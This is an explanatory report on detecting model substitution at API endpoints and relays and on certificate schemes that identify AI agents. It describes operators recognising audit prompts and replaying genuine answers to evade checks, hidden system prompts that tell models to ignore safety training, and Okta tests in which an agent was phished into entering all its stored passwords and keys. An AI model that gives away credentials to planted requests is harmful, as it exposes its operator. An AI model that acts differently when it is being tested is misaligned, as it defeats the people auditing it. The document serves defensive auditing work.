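Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to detect small changes from the text alone. They look for prompts to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens, and call them border inputs. Suppose the candidates are A and B, and g is A's lead over B in the raw scores that the model computes before turning them into probabilities. At temperature T, the probability of A is

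1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

Now let someone change the model very slightly, so that g rises by 0.01.

| Temperature | A and B start level (g goes from 0 to 0.01) | A starts well ahead (g goes from 2 to 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 88.1% → 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the tester would need tens of thousands of replies to notice either change. At a very low temperature, a few replies are enough if the tokens were equally likely before the change. If A was already much more likely, the tester would not notice the change however many replies they collected.

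The researchers prove a general version of this. For two tokens, the strength of the signal relative to the noise in each reply is d² × p(1 − p) / T², where d is the change in g and p is the probability of A. When the tokens are equally likely, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the signal grows without limit as T falls. When one token is more likely, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², so the signal disappears.

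Exact ties should almost never happen, because the scores can take so many values, but Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts that behave like ties. They attribute these "border inputs" to rounding and small differences between runs, which can change the answer from A to B between requests when the two scores are close. To find border inputs, they send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep any that get two different answers. 1,000 prompts were enough to find at least one on 73% of the 131 endpoints they tested. Each endpoint needs its own search, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model.

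Once the tester has a border input, the simplest test compares which tokens appear. The tester the first time collects 50 replies and records the set of first tokens, say A and B. Later, the tester collects a few more replies and raises an alarm if the two sets differ. If a change has broken the tie in favour of A, every new reply will start with A, and the absence of B will raise the alarm.

With only three new replies, though, an unchanged model often sets off the same alarm. Three As and three Bs each have a 1/8 chance, so the replies all agree by luck one time in four. Using five prompts and raising the alarm if any of them fails increases the chance of a false alarm to 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%.

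The tester can make better use of the five prompts by averaging their results. For each prompt, the tester measures the distance between the new shares of A and B and the old ones by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. If the old shares were 50% each, three matching replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model averages 0.5 only if the three replies match on every prompt, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 tests. Requiring the average to stay high for several days makes a false alarm even less likely, provided that each day's results are independent.

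Chauvin and colleagues used a rule of this kind in a 23-day study of 53 endpoints. Each day, they sent each endpoint five border inputs, or fewer if they had not found five, and repeated each input three times. They counted a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. This rate is higher than in the log-probability study, but the two studies watched different endpoints and used different criteria for detecting a change, so the rates aren't really comparable.

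The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. According to the changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Customers who didn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without realising the model had changed. Two of the other changes may have involved a similar swap of one DeepSeek model for another.

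On TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88, even after the researchers improved it by setting the temperature to zero.

### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a tester can compare the served model's replies with those of a genuine copy. Zhu and colleagues designed their Rank-Based Uniformity Test for this situation.

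The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, once each, and sends every prompt to the local copy 100 times. The tester then uses the copy to score how unlikely each reply is. For each token in a reply, the tester finds its position in the copy's ranking of possible next tokens, from most to least likely, and takes the logarithm of that position. The reply's score is the average of these logarithms. If the endpoint's reply to a prompt scores higher than 30 of the copy's 100 replies, its rank is 0.30.

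If the endpoint runs the same model, its ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because its reply is as likely to be the most unusual in the group as the least. A different model tends to write replies that would be unusual for the copy, so its ranks cluster near one end. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven the spread is.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on operators that send only some of their traffic to a substitute. They varied the share from none to all and averaged the detection rate across that range. They allowed false alarms 5% of the time, so a useless test would score about 0.05. Hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training were easy to detect, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Compressed models, which operators use to save memory, were harder to detect. Scores were between 0.39 and 0.64 for models with 4-bit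 weights. For 8-bit versions, they were 0.05 for two of the three models and 0.13 for the third. An operator could therefore serve an 8-bit copy with little risk that this test would catch it, though the customer might not notice any loss of quality either.

In at least 96% of trials on live services, the test detected a difference between the local copy of a small Llama model and the versions served by Nebius and Novita. It detected a difference in only 9% of trials when the same model ran on a different type of chip. A change of chip alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result, and the researchers did not establish the cause.

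### Auditing resellers

The insurer can't download a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, but if it buys access through a reseller, it can use the developer's own service as the trusted copy. These resellers, also called relays, pass a customer's requests to a model and return the replies, often for less than the developer charges. A relay can read and change everything that passes through it, and can save money by sending requests to a cheaper model.

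Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 relays of this kind that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. The team compared replies from 24 endpoints at three of the most popular relays with the characteristic replies of known models, and 11 endpoints failed the comparison. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own service and about 37% through the relays. If researchers who used the relays got similar results, they may have published findings about models they had never used.

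Later work has made such checks cheap to run. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. Suppose the developer's service picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, and the relay picks it in 18 of 50. If both ran the same model, the best estimate of the share of 7s would be 618 in 1,050, or 59%, and the relay should have picked 7 about 29 times. A chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over four counts, the replies that were 7 and those that were not for each service, and gives 11.3. A relay running the same model would produce a value that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 audits.

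The full method uses five such prompts and sends each one 50 times. Miao and colleagues tested it on 16 models, each posing as each of the others. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the method was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. These were controlled tests on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, and included no live relays.

They also tested relays that serve the right model with different settings. Adding a harmless system prompt or slightly changing the temperature sometimes made an honest endpoint fail. With larger changes, such as an instruction to take on a persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. A relay that fails may therefore have swapped the model, or only put its own instructions in front of the customer's.

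*One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses a similar method to identify models from the first token of their replies to a set of short prompts. It covers 165 models and has an equal error rate of 7.3%, so it rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. As with scans for rare harm, most alarms would be false if few endpoints were fake. A regulator that checked 1,000 endpoints, 50 of them fake, would catch about 46 fakes and wrongly accuse about 69 honest operators.

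Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, audited 20 live relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They built on *KBF* (2026), a method that tests a model on facts at the edge of its knowledge. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually got right and that cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times, through the relay and through the developer's service, and flagged relays whose accuracy clearly differed from that of the developer's service.

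The test flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the developer, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven. Some relays were far less accurate than the developer's own service. For example, one cheap relay's "Claude Opus 5" got 41% of its answers right, while Anthropic's service got 100%.

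The researchers repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model they retested, nine failed both times and seven got a different verdict the second time. One relay that charged the full price had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round but was 25 percentage points less accurate in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The relay may have started sending part of its traffic to an older model. A customer who tested it only in the first round would have missed the change.

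Passing the test is also weak evidence if the substitute is closely related to the real model. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sends a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. The test caught the relay only 4% of the time. When the relay sent half of its requests to Luna, the test caught it 78% of the time. Detection rates in practice may be lower, because the researchers used Luna's answers to help choose the questions.

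For the same question, OpenAI's own service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays each reported more than 4,400. The relays may have added a long hidden system prompt or inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at one relay, and they confirmed that it charged the customer for the extra tokens. Anyone with access to both services can easily compare token counts, which can reveal hidden instructions even when the answers look normal.

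### Version labels supplied by the operator

A simpler approach would be for the operator to label each reply with the exact system that produced it. OpenAI has offered something like this in a field called system_fingerprint, which its documentation says identifies the configuration that served the request.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether such a label can provide referential security, which means that people can later work out which system a safety claim was about. They call a name stable if it leads to the same configuration every time anyone uses it within some context, such as a given period or country. If the name isn't stable, a claim may have been true of the system tested, but nobody can tell whether it applies to the system in use now. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made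 it too agreeable, and reversed the update within four days. The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still held.

Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names. They used the same account, prompt and settings each time, so any variation had to come from OpenAI. The name that varied least, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints. GPT-4.1 returned 223, and the most common one appeared in only 7% of replies.

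Some model names shared fingerprints. GPT-4o had 121 in common with its August 2024 snapshot, nearly all of the snapshot's fingerprints. This overlap is expected because OpenAI documents that the name GPT-4o points to that snapshot.

The number of fingerprints doesn't show that OpenAI kept changing its models. The company has not explained exactly what the field covers, and a new server or software version might change the fingerprint without noticeably affecting the text. The log-probability study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 2025, but its alarm compared each endpoint with that endpoint's recent behaviour, so constant switching between configurations would not have triggered it. Whether or not the models changed, the insurer can't use the fingerprint to confirm that it still has the January system. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer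 interface.

### Conflicting results and recognisable tests

When two tests disagree about a commercial endpoint, there is usually no way to tell which is right. *AgentProv* (2026) introduces a test based on which tools a model chooses to use, and compares it with two of the methods above on nine endpoints. The new test accepted seven of the nine as genuine, the Rank-Based Uniformity Test accepted two, and Model Equality Testing accepted one. A likely reason is that hidden system prompts change a model's wording more than its choice of tools. If so, all three tests could be working properly but measuring different things, and the insurer would have to decide whether it objects to a new system prompt or only to a new model.

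An operator that wants to cheat can also try to detect the tests, since hardly any real customer sends the letter "x" every hour or asks for a random colour 50 times in a row. It could then send those requests to the genuine model or replay stored answers. An operator can also make tests more expensive unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which ended one-token tests there.

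The Rank-Based Uniformity Test is harder to spot because it uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once. The insurer could do something similar by mixing some of January's claims into July's traffic, sending them from its usual account, and counting how many the model now sorts differently. It would need to have run the same claims twice in January to know how many differences to expect by chance. This costs more than sending "x", so the insurer might run a cheaper test every hour and resend the old claims only when that test raises an alarm.

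Partial substitution remains difficult to detect even if the operator can't recognise the test. Suppose the operator sends 5% of requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. A daily check with 15 requests would miss the cheaper model on 46% of days. On the other days, it would usually get only one or two odd replies, which isn't enough to keep the average distance high for the four days in a row required to prevent false alarms. *API-TAIL* looks for the odd replies themselves. It assumes that an honest change of settings makes all the replies slightly more or less typical of the model, while a substitute adds a few replies that the real model would be very unlikely to write.

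All of these methods check only the responses to the tester's own requests. If an operator serves the genuine model to the insurer and a weaker one to its other customers, the insurer's tests will all pass.

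## Certificates that say who is running an AI agent

In the previous section's tests, the insurer chooses which endpoint to call. A website's owner doesn't choose which AI agents visit, and the site has to respond or refuse almost immediately, so it can't send the agent fifty test prompts first. The owner mostly wants to know which company runs the agent, in order to apply the site's rules and know whom to complain to.

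Suppose the insurer now runs its own agent, which visits garages' websites, collects quotes for repairing customers' cars, and books repairs that cost no more than €2,000. Each request carries a label naming the software that sent it, but anyone can put any name there. A garage could keep a list of the insurer's internet addresses, but an agent on rented servers uses addresses that belong to the cloud company. The insurer could also agree a password with each garage, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes this as impractical for more than a few partners.

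### Where the idea came from

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID linked to information that other people could look up. An investigator could use the ID to find out whom to question after an accident, and someone dealing with a malfunctioning system could find out whom to ask to shut it down. They thought IDs would be most useful for systems that can have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

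*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on where an agent gets its authority. Its design builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "sign in with Google" buttons. One signed token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has allowed the agent to do. A garage that checked all three would know that its visitor was an agent, whose agent it was, and whether it was allowed to book a repair.

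### One agent from key to revocation

No finished standard covers an agent's whole life, so the steps below combine two proposals. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)*, adapts X.509, the certificate format that websites use, to agents. The insurer's agent would get its certificate like this:

1. When the agent starts, its software generates a key pair. The private key ideally stays in a hardware module that makes signatures but never releases the key.
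2. The software sends the public key to the insurer's own certificate authority. It adds the name it wants, say agent://insurer.example/claims/repair-agent/7f3a, and evidence of which model and software the agent runs.
3. The authority checks the evidence, and checks that the name falls within the insurer's domain.
4. The authority enters the certificate in at least one public log, where the insurer can look for certificates that someone else has obtained in its name.
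5. The authority signs the certificate, which lasts an hour by default, and sends it to the agent.

The insurer's authority also has a certificate, issued by a root authority and valid for one to five years. The root authority therefore has to check who the insurer is, but may have done so years before this agent existed. The insurer then vouches for its own agents unless it pays an outside auditor to examine them.

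The agent now asks a garage for a quote. In Meunier and Major's scheme, usually called Web Bot Auth, it adds three lines to the request:

```
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.insurer.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796461200;expires=1796461500;keyid="q7Xw...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:hT4k...:
```

The first line gives the address where the insurer publishes its agents' public keys. The second lists what the signature covers: the garage's domain, the type of request, the page, and the address in the first line. It also gives a fingerprint of the key and the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, in seconds since 1970. Here the signature is valid for five minutes. The third line is the signature.

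The garage's software then makes its checks.

1. It fetches the insurer's keys from the address, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the one with the matching fingerprint.
2. It checks the times, and checks that the signature covers the garage's own domain.
3. It verifies the signature with the public key.
4. If the agent has also presented a certificate, the software follows the chain to a root it trusts, looks for revocations, and compares the agent's listed powers with what it is asking for.

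Web Bot Auth doesn't need the fourth step. The garage accepts the key because it came over a secure connection from the insurer's domain, so the garage is relying on the domain's ordinary web certificate. The Signature-Key draft would let an agent send its X.509 chain along with the signed request. Pauly (2026) opened a call for adoption of the draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards.

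The lookup in the first step is easy to get wrong. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at their own address and sends the garage a request that correctly gives that address. The garage stores the key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but gives the insurer's address. If the garage looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it finds the stored key, verifies the signature and records a visit from the insurer. The insurer can't notice this, because the garage never fetches the insurer's keys. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up the address and the key together.

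They also warn that signatures can be copied. Their minimum signature covers the website's domain and the address of the keys, but not the page or the type of request. Someone who found a signed request in a leaked server log, perhaps one asking for opening hours, could attach its signature to a booking until the signature expired. The insurer's signature also covers the page and the type of request, so a copy would work only for the same type of request to the same page. To protect what it enters in a booking form, the agent has to add a hash of the contents and sign that too.

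In Sharif's scheme, the agent renews each certificate halfway through the certificate's life, so it uses about 48 a day. If the insurer retires the agent early or suspects a break-in, its certificate authority revokes the certificate and publishes a new revocation list within 60 seconds. Web Bot Auth has no revocation, so the insurer deletes the key from its published set, and each garage stops accepting the key when it next fetches the set.

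### What the 2026 drafts add to a certificate

Sharif's April proposal adds five extensions to an ordinary X.509 certificate. Sharif's July proposal, *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (2026), uses a single extension with somewhat different contents.

| Information | April draft | July draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A score from 0 to 100 that falls over time | A level from 0 to 4 |
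| Capabilities | Addresses of permitted tools, with spending and rate limits | Named actions, such as "read_data" or "pay" |
| Delegation | Hash of the parent agent's certificate, position in the chain, and optionally the human at the top | How many further links the agent may add |
| Model provenance | Model family, version and hosting software, with an optional hash of the agent's code | Name of the platform that manages the agent |
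| Evidence for capabilities | Who checked them: nobody but the operator, the authority, an outside auditor, or hardware | No separate field |
| Emergency stop | No separate field | A web address that halts the agent |

Software that doesn't recognise the July extension can ignore it and still accept the certificate. The new certificates therefore work with existing systems, but a ban on payments has no effect at a garage whose software doesn't recognise the extension. Sharif's April draft required websites to refuse an agent whose certificate had no capabilities extension, but in the July draft, an empty list of capabilities means that only the trust level restricts the agent. Sharif advises against using an empty list in production.

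The trust score has a simple formula:

score now = max(0, last score − hourly loss × hours since the last update)

An agent with 80 points that loses 2 an hour has 60 after ten hours and 40 after twenty. Each successful operation that a website reports adds 0.5 to 2 points, so one to four successes an hour keep the score steady. A policy breach loses the agent 10 to 25 points, and 13 successes at 2 points each offset the largest penalty. An operator could therefore raise its agent's score by sending many harmless requests. Sharif tries to limit this by capping how many reports the authority accepts from each website and by flagging sudden rises.

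The model provenance field would matter most to someone who wants to know which model is running, but it is also the easiest to fake. Sharif concedes that an operator can trivially falsify self-declared provenance. An authority could test the agent from outside before issuing the certificate, but it would face the same difficulties as the insurer, and the operator could change the model an hour later.

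Sharif, whose company is CyberSecAI, wrote both drafts as an individual, and neither is a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft. The IETF states in a notice on individual drafts, including Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, that it has not endorsed them and that they have no formal standing. The April draft expired on 10 October 2026, and the July draft expires in January 2027.

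### From user to agent to sub-agent

A claims handler at the insurer tells the agent to get a customer's car repaired for up to €2,000. The handler's quickest way to set this up is to give the agent her own password for the garage's website. NIST's post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) describes this as a common pattern. The garage's records then list the booking under her name, and nobody can tell later whether she or the agent made it. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) want to replace such impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the agent would prove what the user had allowed it to do and websites could tell the agent from the user.

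Certification gets harder when the agent starts a sub-agent, for example to collect quotes from twenty garages at once. In Sharif's April draft, the sub-agent's certificate contains the hash of the agent's certificate, so nobody can attach it to a different parent. Before issuing it, the authority checks that the sub-agent's capabilities, spending limit and trust score don't exceed those of its parent. A €500 spending limit would pass this check, but €2,500 would not. Sharif recommends a maximum depth of five. If the authority revokes the agent's certificate, it must also revoke the certificates of all the agent's descendants.

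This rule compares each sub-agent with its parent but does not limit what the sub-agents can spend in total. The agent could start ten of them with limits of €2,000 each, allowing them to spend €20,000 together. Sharif makes whoever takes the payment responsible for enforcing the limits, but each garage sees only its own bookings. A bank or card company that handled all the payments could enforce a combined limit.

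Several signatures on one request don't prove delegation. Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that uses another company's browser to fetch a page. Both sign the request, and the browser's signature covers the agent's. The website can tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Another approach is for the user to sign each transaction. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a design by Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials. The user's private key stays on their phone, and the agent has to ask the phone for a signed mandate that ties the amount and the other party to the transaction. A mandate to pay one garage €1,740 for one repair would be useless to a thief. Indicio has shown an AI agent checking a person's credential, but agents that check each other and pass on authority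 are still only planned.

A person asked to approve everything may start approving requests without considering them. NIST compares this with attacks in which thieves send so many login prompts that the victim eventually taps "allow". A claims handler who gets forty requests a day may do the same, which would make her approval weak evidence of what she intended.

Governments have barely started on this part. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that in November 2026 Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated existing identity systems strong at confirming who approved an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to check that a particular action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

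### Other ways to identify an agent

Certificates and Web Bot Auth have two main alternatives, and an operator can combine them.

| Approach | Who vouches for the agent | What a successful check establishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent certificates (X.509) | A certificate authority | The key belongs to the named agent | Websites must trust the authority and understand any new fields |
| Web Bot Auth | Whoever controls the web address | The owner of that address published the key that signed the request | No delegation or revocation |
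| Workload identities | The platform that runs the program | Which program is making the request | Outsiders must decide to trust that platform |
| Verifiable credentials | Any issuer, such as a bank | A particular claim, such as authority to spend | Everyone must agree which issuers to trust |

The computing platform issues a workload identity based on its record of which program it started and where. The usual format is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A SPIFFE identity can be an X.509 certificate, so this approach overlaps with the first row. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that Amazon's cloud service is previewing SPIFFE identities for agents. Companies can use them to tell apart agents that share the same role and permissions, for example to find out which one deleted a file.

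Many agents instead use an API key or a bearer token, a string that works for anyone who has it. IETF's *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload HTTP-Sig* (2026) describes a safer method. A program signs each request with a private key that matches its identity token, so a thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it without the key.

Verifiable credentials are signed statements that the holder can show to different parties, sometimes without revealing everything in them. For example, an insurer's AI agent could prove to a garage that it has authority to pay a €1,740 bill without revealing that its limit is €2,000. If the garage knew the limit, it might charge more.

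### What standards bodies, agencies and companies were doing in 2026

Web Bot Auth has advanced the furthest at the IETF among proposals for identifying agents to websites they have never dealt with. Its draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (IETF, 2026), became a working-group document on 1 September, according to the document history. The draft may still change, and it leaves delegation to another document.

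In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked how companies might identify agents and how existing standards might need to change, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The center received about 650 emailed responses, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More people wanted to develop the existing standards than to start again. In October, Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have an identity separate from its user's, people should be able to trace it to whoever launched it, and its access should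 be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and plans to publish a guide with working examples.

US intelligence agencies have a similar problem inside their own networks. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports an August speech by Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer. Cossa said that security policy had aimed to give users as little access as possible, while an agent needs enough access to work independently. He argued that giving agents this access could succeed only with a common identity system, in effect a digital birth certificate for each agent. The government has no such system across its agencies. Cossa's office planned to begin testing tools in the autumn.

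Payment companies have a more direct interest, because card rules currently provide the main legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. Visa, Mastercard and Google have schemes for agent payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed HTTP requests like those in Web Bot Auth, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's instructions in signed mandates.

Most figures on adoption come from companies that sell identity or security products. Biometric Update's *16% companies already issuing AI agent certificates* reports the share found in a survey of 300 IT leaders in the United States and Europe by HID, which sells PKI services. Even if HID chose its respondents at random, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 20%. The share was 18% in the United States and 13% in Europe, but a gap of that size could be due to chance in a sample this small. A company that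 issues these certificates may have one trial agent or thousands, and may use the certificates only on its own network.

Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, surveyed more than 1,600 technical leaders and found that 46% still used shared API keys for agents. DataDome, which sells bot protection, found that traffic posing as known agents got through on roughly 80% of the sites it tested. This suggests that few sites check an agent's identity, though some may admit everyone. It doesn't show that anyone can forge the signatures. Both figures come second-hand from Biometric Update.

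### Stolen keys

An agent can give away its own credentials. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, which sells identity products. The researchers asked one agent to fill in a form for a fictitious business, and it entered all its stored passwords and keys. Another gave the researchers a token and only then warned that someone should revoke it. A hardware module would have prevented these leaks, because an agent can't reveal a key it never sees. But someone who controls the agent could still have it sign requests for as long as they stay in control.

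A thief can do more with a stolen key the longer websites keep accepting it. The table assumes that the operator reports the theft immediately and that the thief sends 1,000 requests a minute, which is slow for an agent, according to Sharif.

| What finally stops the thief | Longest delay | Requests in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a 200-day certificate, the current maximum for public websites | 200 days | 288 million |
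| Expiry of a 47-day certificate, the maximum from 2029 | 47 days | 68 million |
| A weekly revocation list | 7 days | 10 million |
| A key set that websites refresh daily, as in Meunier and Major's example | 1 day | 1.4 million |
| Expiry of a one-hour certificate | 1 hour | 60,000 |
| A revocation list that websites fetch every minute | 1 minute | 1,000 |

Short certificate lifetimes offer little protection if someone who steals the key can renew the certificate, so Sharif requires fresh evidence at each renewal. A thief who has only the key may not be able to supply that evidence, but one who has taken over the agent's machine probably can.

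Short certificate lifetimes also make everyone depend more on the authority. If agents renew their one-hour certificates after 30 minutes and the authority goes offline, the first agents stop working half an hour later and all of them have stopped within the hour. Companies already struggle with longer lifetimes. *PKI Under Pressure*, an Infosecurity Magazine article sponsored by HID, reports that respondents to HID's survey had about one certificate incident a quarter. While 76% had introduced automation for renewals, only 44% had for revocation.

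The proposals differ on what to do when a check fails because a server is down. In Sharif's July draft, a platform that can't reach the emergency-stop address must treat the agent as revoked. This is safer if the agent has gone wrong, but an attacker could halt the insurer's agents by knocking that address offline. Meunier and Major tell websites to keep using the keys they have already stored, so that an outage doesn't shut out every agent an operator runs. But an attacker who blocks access to the key set can then keep a stolen key working for longer.

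### Mistaken and compromised authorities

Sometimes an authority certifies a thief's own key, so the thief doesn't need to steal one. Microsoft's *Security Bulletin MS01-017* (2001) reports that the authority VeriSign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to someone who falsely claimed to work there. VeriSign revoked them, but browsers couldn't find the revocation list because the certificates didn't contain its address, so Microsoft had to send out a software update.

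A break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar did far more damage. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that an intruder had issued at least 531 false certificates in July 2011. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. It missed one, dated 10 July, that worked for any Google website. Attackers used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran until DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August, after a user there reported a browser warning. Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the certificate. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar entirely, which also affected Dutch government websites, and the company went bankrupt in September.

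The Google certificate was in circulation for 50 days, so a 47-day limit would have cut that by only three days. Even a one-hour limit would not help while an intruder controls the certificate authority, because the intruder can keep issuing new certificates. Public logs would have helped more, because Google could have seen in them a certificate it had never requested.

An authority can also do its job properly and still certify a fraudster. Someone who registers insurer-claims.example does control that domain, and a garage may not notice that it isn't the insurer's. Sharif proposes that each garage accept agents only from organisations on a list it has prepared in advance. This would stop the fraudster, but it would also block every honest operator that the garage hasn't heard of.

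### What the cryptographic findings of late 2026 mean for certificates

Most certificates still use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, which a large quantum computer could break. Two replacements were approved in 2024: ML-DSA, whose security depends on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on hash functions.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its internal models had found, including a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than earlier methods. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum algorithms.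 After assessing the results, NIST said on 3 December in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remains confident in its standards.

In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's. Operators therefore have a reason to replace older algorithms sooner, though they can't yet judge for themselves how urgent this is, and nothing in the published results is a reason to abandon ML-DSA.

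The risk to signatures depends on how long people rely on a key. Someone who breaks the key of today's one-hour certificate in 2032 gains almost nothing, because the certificate has expired, whereas an encrypted message recorded today can still be read once its encryption is broken. Root keys are a bigger worry. Sharif's root keys would last 10 to 20 years, and anyone who broke one could issue certificates for any agent below it. An old signed statement is also at risk if it has to serve as evidence in court after forgers can break its algorithm. A trusted timestamp from before the break would help, as long as the timestamp's own signature is still secure.

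Sharif recommends a transition in which each certificate carries two signatures, one classical and one using ML-DSA, and websites accept it only if both are valid. A forger would then have to break both algorithms. This protects a garage only once it refuses certificates that have only a classical signature, because until then a forger can leave out the ML-DSA signature.

The new signatures are also much bigger. An Ed25519 signature, one of the elliptic-curve kinds in Sharif's draft, takes 64 bytes, while a signature from the ML-DSA version he names takes 3,309. An agent that signs every request would have to send the larger signature each time. In HID's survey, just 12% of companies were running post-quantum pilots, and 37% were only following standards and industry guidance.

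### Privacy, gatekeepers and small operators

If an agent uses the same key everywhere, websites can compare records and follow it across sites. In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, the company Indicio argues that this would let them track where an agent's user travels. It also objects to a central list of approved agents, because whoever ran the list would see every booking and could charge for each check, and an outage might stop all the agents from working. These objections are reasonable, though Indicio sells an alternative.

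Meunier and Major reply that keys should represent a company or a role, never a particular person. That works for the insurer, whose agent acts for thousands of customers, but a household's agent acts for only a few people, so its key could still identify them. The Signature-Key draft would let such an agent use a different pseudonymous key on each site. A website could then recognise a returning visitor without learning who it was, but an agent it had banned could come back with a new key.

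Public logs also reveal information about companies. In Sharif's April scheme, anyone could read the capabilities and trust scores of the insurer's agents, and a garage could look up the agent's spending limit before quoting a price. Sharif recommends uninformative agent names, but these would not hide the limit.

Identification can also help large companies decide who gets to use the web. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google, which runs agents of its own. Under their draft, anyone with a web address can publish a key without either company's approval. They write that a missing signature is no evidence against a visitor. But each website makes its own rules, and these already vary. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised outside agents, after seeing unintended purchases and misuse of customers' accounts.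 Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible.

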